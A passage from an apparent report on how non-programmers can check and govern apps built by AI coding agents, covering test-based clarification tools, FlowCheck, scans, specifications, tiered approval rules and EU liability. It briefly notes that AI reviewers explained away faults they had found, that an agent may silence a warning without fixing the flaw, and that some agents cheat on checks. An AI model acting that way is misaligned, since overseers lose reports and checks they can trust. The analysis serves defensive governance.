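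Fakhoury and colleagues tested whether judging proposed tests helps programmers choose correct code. Their 15 participants, most of them doctoral students, each did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. In each task, they had to find the one correct program among five suggestions. They succeeded 40% of the time on average when they were asked no questions, and 84% of the time when they first judged whether two proposed tests should pass. When they judged tests, they also reported less mental effort and took no longer.

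Part of the improvement came from the study's design, because the researchers chose tests that were certain to eliminate at least one faulty program. In a larger trial, the answers came from the correct solution instead of from people, and the accuracy of the model's first suggestion rose by about 46 percentage points within five questions. Real users will sometimes answer incorrectly.

In a third version, participants had to type the expected result themselves, and success fell to 64%, which was not significantly better than having no questions. One test asked for the smallest whole number, starting from zero, that was missing from 1, 2, 4, 6. Half of the people who had to type the answer entered 3 instead of 0, while everyone who was shown 0 accepted it. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the AI had suggested it. They recommend letting users skip a question,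 because a wrong answer makes the system throw out every correct program.

Everyone in the experiment was a programmer, and participants could both run the code and answer the questions. The manager might find a question about appointments easier than a programmer finds one about lists of numbers, but the experiment can't show that.

TiCoder can miss the open records. If all six drafts let Ana open Ben's record, the two-account test scores 0/6 = 0, which gives the system no basis for asking about it.

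*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that might do better because it starts from questions rather than from differences that happen to appear between programs. The system generates possible questions, removes any that the request already answers, and builds programs for two plausible answers to each remaining question. It shows the user a question only if the two programs behave differently. The user could therefore be asked "May one patient open another's record?" even if an agent left to itself would always make the same mistake. The model would still have to generate that question and test both programs with two patients.

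CONTRA scored higher than the coding agents Claude Code and OpenHands on recall, the share of necessary questions a system asks, and on a measure that also penalises unnecessary ones. These scores don't measure whether non-programmers answer the questions correctly. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) tested another assistant that asks questions before it writes code and found that users strongly preferred it. However, people can prefer an assistant without getting more accurate programs from it.

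### Pointing at the screen or asking a second AI

Vir and colleagues built FlowCheck for people who know what a button should do but can't read the code behind it. The user clicks on parts of the running app to complete a sentence of the form "When I take this action, these update". FlowCheck turns the sentence into a formula such as:

P(w(appointments) | A(cancelButton)) = 1

This means pressing the cancel button must always change the list of appointments. A value of 0 would mean it must never change the list. FlowCheck then searches the code, without running the app, for any path that breaks the rule. A rule can also require an action to contact an outside service. For example, a rule that booking must contact the email service would reveal that the clinic's "Confirmation sent" message is fake.

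The researchers planted 30 faults in four small apps modelled on well-known websites. FlowCheck found all 30 and raised no false alarms. They also gave the faulty code to three AI models, using three prompts with each. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 with a list of features and a checklist of unusual cases, found 26 faults, and most combinations found far fewer. The models were good at spotting a wrong value in one place, but often missed faults that depended on two parts of the program.

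The comparison favours FlowCheck because it had an exact statement of each rule that the planted faults broke, while the models had at most a feature list and a general checklist. The result shows that FlowCheck translates rules into checks accurately, but not that a user would think of all the rules. FlowCheck's rules could fully express only 11 of the 23 naturally occurring faults that Vir and colleagues collected.

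FlowCheck also can't fully check apps built with React or Vue, two popular toolkits for web pages. It checks where a number comes from but not the arithmetic, and its rules have no built-in way to express who owns a record. Vir and colleagues have not yet tested it with users, including whether non-programmers can write the rules.

The AI reviewers' mistakes show a risk of relying on a second AI. With the most detailed prompt, the models sometimes found a planted fault and then explained it away. In one app, the button for saving a favourite did nothing for business customers. A model classified this as "dead code, not a defect" because the shop had no business customers at the time. That argument is reasonable only while the shop has no business customers, and a non-programmer would have trouble answering it.

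Stating the rules first seemed to help the AI reviewers too. When Vir and colleagues had the models write their own rules for one app before looking for faults, Claude found six of the seven faults instead of five, DeepSeek found five instead of three, and Gemini found four instead of three. This is only weak evidence because the test covered one app with seven faults.

AI review worked much better than this when Deng and colleagues gave their AI auditors detailed security instructions. Just asking the agent to review its own changes barely helped in their replay experiment. A manager who wants an AI review should therefore start a fresh session, preferably with another model, and give it specific rules to check, such as who may open which record. They should also expect false alarms, since more than two-fifths of the auditors' distinct findings failed further checks.

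### Security scans

An automated scan requires almost no work from the user. Some scanners search the source code for known patterns of weakness, such as a password written into the program. Others compare the app's libraries with a public list of faulty versions. A third type tests the live app from the outside and can find a database that is accessible without a login. The user gets a list of warnings, usually ranked by severity.

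These tools are good at finding faults that look the same in every program, but the rule about who may open which record is specific to the clinic. With two accounts, a scanner that visits the live app could repeat Ana's test across hundreds of pages, but somebody would have to set up the accounts and specify which records belong to whom.

The warnings are also hard to use without technical knowledge. Nearly every site that Symbiotic Security scanned had some flaw, so the manager learns very little about their own app from a warning alone. They can paste the list into the agent and ask for repairs, but the agent might remove a warning without removing the danger. They should therefore run the scan and their acceptance tests again after the repairs.

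### Specifications and proofs

A proof can cover every possible case, not just the ones somebody tests. It requires somebody to first write a formal specification, an exact description of what the program must do. A program called a verifier then checks whether the code satisfies the specification.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) shows how ambiguous an ordinary request can be. "Remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. A formal specification has to state which is meant. AI can now write both the specification and the code. In one successful case, a system turned the written standards for 20 network message formats into programs with proofs of correctness.

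Network standards, though, define valid messages in great detail. The clinic has no such document, and Lahiri stresses that only the user can say whether a specification is right. *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?* (2025) had language models write programs together with their proofs. It checked both that the proofs succeeded and that the specifications were strict enough, because a program can easily satisfy a specification that requires very little.

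Experts can miss this too. One AI-written specification described a program that finds the items two lists have in common. It required that the result contain no repeats, and that:

x is in the result ⇒ x is in both lists

Expert reviewers had rated it "strong". But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list contains no wrong items. The correct version requires the reverse as well:

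x is in the result ⇔ x is in both lists

An automated check found the mistake by altering correct outputs and testing whether the specification rejected them. A non-programmer could supply the examples of correct output for such a check even if they couldn't read the specification.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) describes a system that proves a program fits the user's request, then lists in ordinary language the choices in the program that the request didn't specify, such as who will own a new file. The user's task here is to confirm or reject each choice. The system works on instructions for setting up computers, where such a list can be fairly short. Lahiri writes that how people should work with AI on specifications is largely unexplored, and the user study he relies on is TiCoder's, which had 15 programmers.

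A proof could mislead the clinic's manager if the specification is incomplete. A verifier could prove that the faulty app obeys the rule "Only a logged-in patient can open a record", since Ana is logged in when she opens Ben's record. "A patient can open only their own record" rules that out, but an app that shows no records to anyone would also satisfy it. The specification also has to include rules that patients can open their own records and that receptionists can open all of them. The manager is probably the only person who will remember that a parent needs to open a young child's record.

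## Rules for software deployed by citizen developers

Remembering that parents need access doesn't help the manager tell whether the app gives it to them and to nobody else. Yet the manager is often the person who publishes the app. Official guidance on AI-written software relies heavily on human approval, so it matters who approves the software and what they can judge.

### What an approval is worth

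An approval protects patients only if the approver refuses faulty programs more often than sound ones. Suppose a cautious manager who can't assess apps refuses one in five of them on instinct. If 30% of 1,000 apps let patients open each other's records, the manager approves 240 of the 300 faulty apps and 560 of the 700 sound ones. Of the 800 apps that get through, 30% are still faulty. The same is true for any refusal rate r that doesn't depend on the fault, because (1 − r) cancels out:

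P(fault | approved) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − r)] = p

Telling the manager to be more careful therefore changes nothing unless they also get evidence they can understand. The approval may even do harm if colleagues think it means somebody has checked who can open the records.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, puts "blind trust" first in its list of ten security risks in citizen development. It advises security teams to assume that citizen developers will accept what a tool produces without checking it independently. In one of its invented examples, a citizen developer asks an AI tool for an account that can read a company's stored files but not change them. The tool writes settings that seem to work but mistakenly give the account full control, and the developer can't tell.

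Rules written for programmers don't fit software deployed by citizen developers. *AI Governance Card* (Abiola and Maffeo, 2026) sets out how Maryland's state government may use AI coding tools. Before adding code to a project, a person must fully understand it and be able to explain how it works. Someone who can't read code can't honestly meet that condition, so the rule either excludes them or encourages them to pretend they understand. Alex Roberts, who works on AI adoption in the Australian government, describes a wider version of the problem, in which rules once aimed at a small group of specialists now apply to a much broader group.

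The manager's approval is more useful when it covers things they know. They can confirm the appointment lengths and sign a list of who may open which records, including the rule about parents. Another person or a tool then has to verify that the app enforces the list.

### Who else can do the checking

The company that hosts an app can prevent some leaks by keeping every new app private until its owner chooses to make it public. In 2021 UpGuard found 38 million records open to anyone on websites made with Microsoft Power Apps, a low-code platform. The websites belonged to 47 organisations, including Microsoft. Their makers could have restricted access, but the restriction was off by default. If Microsoft's own staff missed the setting, a clinic manager could easily miss one like it. Microsoft responded by changing the default for new sites.

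OWASP lists the Power Apps leak among its real cases and recommends safe default settings that are hard to disable. It also notes that many settings are made per app rather than for the whole organisation, so the business user who built the app chooses them instead of an administrator.

Hosting companies can also enforce limits that apply whatever the code does, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised in March 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon considers the current risks of AI-generated code intolerable for many organisations. He wants coding tools to produce safe code by default and hosting platforms to contain bad code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. He also calls for "deterministic guardrails", fixed rules that restrict what a program can do even after an attacker has taken it over.

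For example, the host could let the clinic's app contact only the database and the email service. If faulty code tried to send the patient list anywhere else, the host would block it. This restriction wouldn't stop Ana from opening Ben's record, since the host doesn't have the clinic's access rules.

An automated gate is a program that blocks an app's release until the app passes certain checks. OWASP recommends one that reviews all new or changed code before release. Computer Weekly reports that the UK's Government Digital Service also calls for sufficient tests and a vulnerability scan when software goes live automatically. A gate applies its checks consistently, but it misses any problem that its scans and tests miss. The coding agent should not be able to edit the gate or its tests, given how often some agents cheat on checks.

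The Government Digital Service also warns against building software that depends on a particular answer to a prompt, because the same prompt can produce different code next time. For the same reason, an approval should apply to only one saved version of the app. If the manager asks for a new button on Monday and the agent rewrites the login code while adding it, Friday's approval doesn't cover the new login code, and the app has to go through the gate again.

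A gate must also be able to stop a release. SC Magazine UK's *Vibe Coding Risks Are Real* describes research by the security company Checkmarx in which 75% of firms admitted that they sometimes or frequently deploy code they know is vulnerable. Checkmarx sells tools for finding such code, so it has an interest in the result, and some of the faults may have been minor. Even so, a warning that anyone can dismiss is not enough for an app that holds medical records.

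Only a person can judge some of the remaining questions. OWASP recommends that security teams help review applications with access to sensitive data, and Maryland requires a colleague to review all significant AI-generated code. The reviewer of the clinic's app would look for where the code enforces each item on the manager's signed list. The list is more useful than a general request to "check the app", because the reviewer can't guess the rule about parents. Even a good reviewer will still miss some faults.

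Organisations can make the decisions that individual builders shouldn't have to make. In the UK's Ministry of Justice, a central office keeps the list of approved AI coding tools and models and sets the mandatory configuration for data protection, access, logging and retention. Employees can use the approved tools without working out whether a company will train its models on their code. Maryland requires agencies to record their use of coding assistants in a state inventory. A list of the finished apps would be at least as useful, because people need to know an app exists before they can repair it.

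The organisation also has to manage the accounts that apps use to reach data. OWASP describes a citizen developer who connects an app to a database with their own login. Everyone who uses the app then acts under that person's name, so if a user finds a way to delete records, the log shows only the builder. In another example, an analyst moves to a new job while several programs continue to run on the analyst's account. OWASP recommends using dedicated accounts with as few rights as possible and letting only authorised people create new connections to live systems.

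### How official guidance ranks the risk

Few organisations could apply all of these controls to every program. The central rule in *Managing security risks in vibe coding*, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued in October 2026, is that review, testing and approval should increase with risk. The guidance applies to anyone in an organisation who uses or oversees vibe coding. For example, a prototype or internal tool without sensitive data carries less risk than a login tool that handles secrets or personal information, or a program that supports critical infrastructure.

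Under the Canadian guidance, people with little programming experience may build projects with AI, but producing secure and reliable software for real use still takes technical expertise. The user remains responsible for directing the work and validating the result. A non-programmer with a high-risk app can meet both conditions only by bringing in someone with that expertise.

Maryland's rules rank risk mainly by how much an AI coding tool does on its own. Tools that complete a line as a developer types are low risk, tools that write large blocks of code from prompts are medium risk, and agents that edit files and run commands are high risk. Any tool is also high risk if employees let it open sensitive files or run commands without explicit approval.

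Maryland's levels mostly describe what could go wrong while somebody builds a program, such as an agent deleting files or copying secrets, whereas the Canadian examples concern the finished program and the data it handles. An organisation needs to ask about both, because a quiz written by a fully autonomous agent can be harmless once it is finished, and a payment system can be dangerous even if a programmer accepted the AI's suggestions one line at a time.

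Maryland's middle level also depends on the user being competent. Abiola and Maffeo consider the risk limited because a person has to copy and paste the code deliberately. This step may help a developer, who can read the code before pasting it, but it doesn't help the clinic manager, who can't.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security takes a narrower view of suitable work in its general guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026). The guidance describes agents as able to automate repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. Building a patient-records app from a few paragraphs of instructions does not meet any of these criteria.

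The NCSC adds a risk that comes from owning software. The Record reports that the agency expects some organisations to replace rented software with "bespoke enough" programs they make with AI. A clinic that rents a booking system leaves the maintenance and much of the security to the vendor. If it builds its own app to avoid the subscription fee, it becomes responsible for that work, probably without hiring anyone to do it.

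### Three programs, three sets of rules

Suppose the manager makes three programs: a script that sorts their own photos on their own computer, a dashboard that shows staff how many appointments the clinic had each week, without names, and the app in which patients book appointments and read their records. In the table, only the last column comes from guidance. The rest illustrates how a clinic might apply it.

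| | Personal script | Internal dashboard | Clinic app | Basis in guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted data | The manager's own files | Weekly totals without names | Made-up patients until release, then only the records the app needs | Abiola and Maffeo allow only synthetic data in development and testing |
| Default visibility | The manager's computer | Staff who have signed in | Nobody without an account, and patients see only records they have a right to see | OWASP recommends safe defaults that are hard to disable |
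| Required tests | A trial on copies of the files | A comparison with a week whose totals are known, and an attempt to open the page while signed out | Tests of every booking and access rule, a security scan and a trial restore of the database, with tests and scan repeated after each change | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wants more testing as risk rises, and Maryland requires tests and scans |
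| Reviewer | The manager | An automated gate, and a technician who checks the connection to the data | A professional with security experience who did not build the app | OWASP wants security teams involved where data is sensitive |
| Named owner | The manager | The manager, with a deputy | The manager for the clinic's rules, and a named developer for the code | Maryland holds developers fully responsible for the final code |
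| Rollback and repair | Copies of the files | Return to the last working version, or count by hand | A tested way to restore the app and its data, a developer on call, an off switch and a paper diary | None of the guidance above sets these steps |

Almost no rules apply to a personal script because whoever takes the risk would also suffer the harm. A script that sorts photos can still delete them, so the manager should run it on copies first.

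The dashboard is the easiest of the three to misjudge. It displays only totals, but to count appointments it may connect to the database that holds patients' names and diagnoses. In one of OWASP's examples, a developer connects an app with an administrator's login, intending users only to view data, but users can change or delete records through the same connection. A dashboard connected to the patient database belongs in the same tier as the clinic app, because it is better to sort programs by the data they can reach than by the data they display. The clinic could avoid the problem by exporting the weekly totals to a separate file and letting the dashboard read only that file.

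Programs also change tiers after release. The consultancy KPMG observes that many organisations treat prototypes as temporary but use them permanently. An opinion piece published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the same habit, in which "just a prototype" becomes something the company is rolling out next week. The clinic could decide in advance which changes require a new assessment, such as adding personal data, giving people outside the clinic access, or letting the program edit records as well as read them.

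A small clinic may be unable to fill the right-hand cells because it has no developer to review the app or to call when it breaks. Under this scheme, it should keep the app as a demonstration with made-up patients and rent a booking system for the real ones. The demonstration would still be useful for showing a vendor or developer what the clinic wants.

### Strict review or light rules

The clinic's patients are a strong argument for strict review, because they didn't choose the app, can't inspect it, and would suffer most from a leak. But reviewing everything takes more time than most organisations have. The median AI-built project in Deng and colleagues' collection had 8,254 lines of code. At 400 lines an hour, a reasonable pace for careful reading, one such project takes about 21 hours to review. An organisation whose employees produce 50 of them a month would need six or seven full-time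 reviewers. If only five of the 50 handled sensitive data, one reviewer could read those five and have time left.

Overloaded reviewers may also start to skim. Most developers in a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues already felt that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents. A rule that a professional must sign off on every app could therefore provide little more assurance than the manager's click.

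Strict rules can also push people towards tools their employer doesn't control. UK Government guidance warns senior officials that prohibiting or delaying AI coding assistants could lead to unregulated use and "unsanctioned shadow IT". A ban would also be hard to enforce because AI is now part of so many programming tools, as TechTarget's *Vibe coding security risks and how to mitigate them* points out.

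A simple model shows how much evasion strict review can tolerate. Suppose that professional review catches a fraction d₁ of the faulty apps that people submit, but that a fraction s of builders avoid it by using unapproved tools. An automated gate catches a smaller fraction, d₂, but is so quick that nobody avoids it. If builders of faulty apps are no more likely than others to avoid review, strict review catches more of them when:

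(1 − s) × d₁ > d₂

If strict review catches 60% of faulty apps and the gate catches 30%, strict review catches more until half of the builders avoid it. With 100 faulty apps and 20% evasion, review catches 48 and the gate catches 30. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a little evasion is a poor argument against strict review. The model leaves out that apps on unapproved platforms are missing from the organisation's inventory, so faults in them may last longer. It also leaves out the useful apps that people never build because they expect the review to take months.

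Evidence from organisations that have tried either approach is thin. The UK Government's guidance says quantitative evaluation of coding assistants is ongoing, and Maryland's rules don't include figures on how many faults they have prevented or how many employees ignore them. A four-month British government trial involved more than 1,000 people, but they were software engineers, and the headline result, according to Computer Weekly, was the time assistants could save. The UK Government also cites a 2023 survey by the programmers' website Stack Overflow as showing that 80% of respondents already used such tools in private projects. That makes it believable that employees evade rules on these tools but doesn't show how many do, and most respondents could read code.

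RedAccess's counts of exposed business apps don't show whether the employers had strict rules, light rules or none, so we can't tell whether they support the warning about shadow IT. The Power Apps leak is better evidence for safe defaults, one part of a light approach, because changing a default protects people without slowing anybody down. It doesn't show that a safe default is enough for an app like the clinic's.

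The tiered approach is the most reasonable compromise on this evidence, although nobody seems to have tested it on citizen developers. Its weakness is that somebody has to put each program in the right tier, and if the builder does this, the scheme relies on the judgement it was supposed to replace. Software can't yet sort programs reliably either, because most citizen-development tools can't automatically classify sensitive data, according to OWASP.

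Controlling access to the data may work better than controlling the apps. If the manager can build anything they like but has to ask a technician before connecting it to the patient database, that request starts the review. The technician can then skip the photo script without relying on the manager to recognise which programs are risky. People could still get around this by exporting the records and uploading them to another service, so the clinic would also have to restrict exports.

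### Who answers for the harm

If an app harms a patient in the European Union, who is legally responsible depends partly on whether the clinic is using its own app or somebody is selling it.

| Law | The clinic's own app | The same app sold to other clinics | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The clinic must protect its patients' data | Each clinic must protect its patients' data, and so must a seller that hosts it | In force since May 2018 |
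| Revised Product Liability Directive | May apply if a defect injures a patient | Applies if a defect injures a patient | Covers products first supplied or used after 9 December 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Does not apply | Applies to an app that clinics or patients install, but usually not to a website alone | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |

The GDPR matters most for the open records. The clinic is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use its patients' data. A controller has the same duties whether an employee, a contractor or an agent wrote the software. The hosting company has its own duties, but the clinic can't hand over its responsibility by accepting the host's terms. The GDPR doesn't apply to the photo script if its use is purely personal.

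Several of these duties correspond closely to faults in the clinic's app. Personal data must not be accessible to an indefinite number of people by default, so a clinic that publishes records because it overlooked a setting has probably broken the law even if no stranger ever looks. The clinic must be able to restore data after a failure, which it can't do without backups, and must have a process for regularly testing its security. It normally has 72 hours after discovering a breach to notify the authorities. A log that attributes every action to the person who built the app would make it hard to find out whose records strangers had opened.

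ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage computer systems, warns that vibe-coded apps may collect data without proper consent, lack a policy for keeping data to a minimum, or store it without encryption or a clear time limit. A clinic often has a legal basis other than consent for keeping records, such as providing treatment, so an agent that adds a consent box may not have solved anything. A rule for when to delete old records may be more important, but a manager who requests a booking app is unlikely to mention it.

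The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and the loss of private data. A breach of privacy doesn't count by itself, so if Ana merely reads Ben's record, he would have to rely on the GDPR, which allows claims for non-material damage. The Directive could apply if the app mixes up their records and Ben receives the wrong medicine.

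The Directive could apply even though the clinic never sold the app. It counts a person or organisation that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, and it covers products first used in the course of a commercial activity. A private clinic would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether a free public clinic would. It is also uncertain how far the company behind the coding agent would be liable, because the agent writes the app but isn't part of it.

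A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. The defence depends on what experts could have known. A competent reviewer can find a missing access check, so the manager could not rely on this defence by saying that they cannot read code.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital elements supplied on the EU market in the course of business. It doesn't cover a tool used only inside the clinic. If the manager starts selling a phone version to other clinics, the new business will have to assess the product's security risks, ship it with secure default settings and deal with vulnerabilities for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Sellers must already send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers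 are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. A seller who can't read the code would need a developer under contract, because five years is a long time to maintain an app by re-prompting.

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight doesn't require anyone to review what a coding agent writes. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants or decide which emergency patients to treat first. An ordinary booking app built by an agent contains no AI itself, and general coding isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The clinic's app could fall under the rule if it used a model to rank emergency patients. The rule was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses, so anyone building such a system should check which date now applies.

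Where the rule applies, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it is failing, resist the tendency to trust it automatically, and override or stop it. The organisation using the system must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The AI Act places no such duty on a clinic when it chooses who will approve the code an agent writes for its patient-records app.
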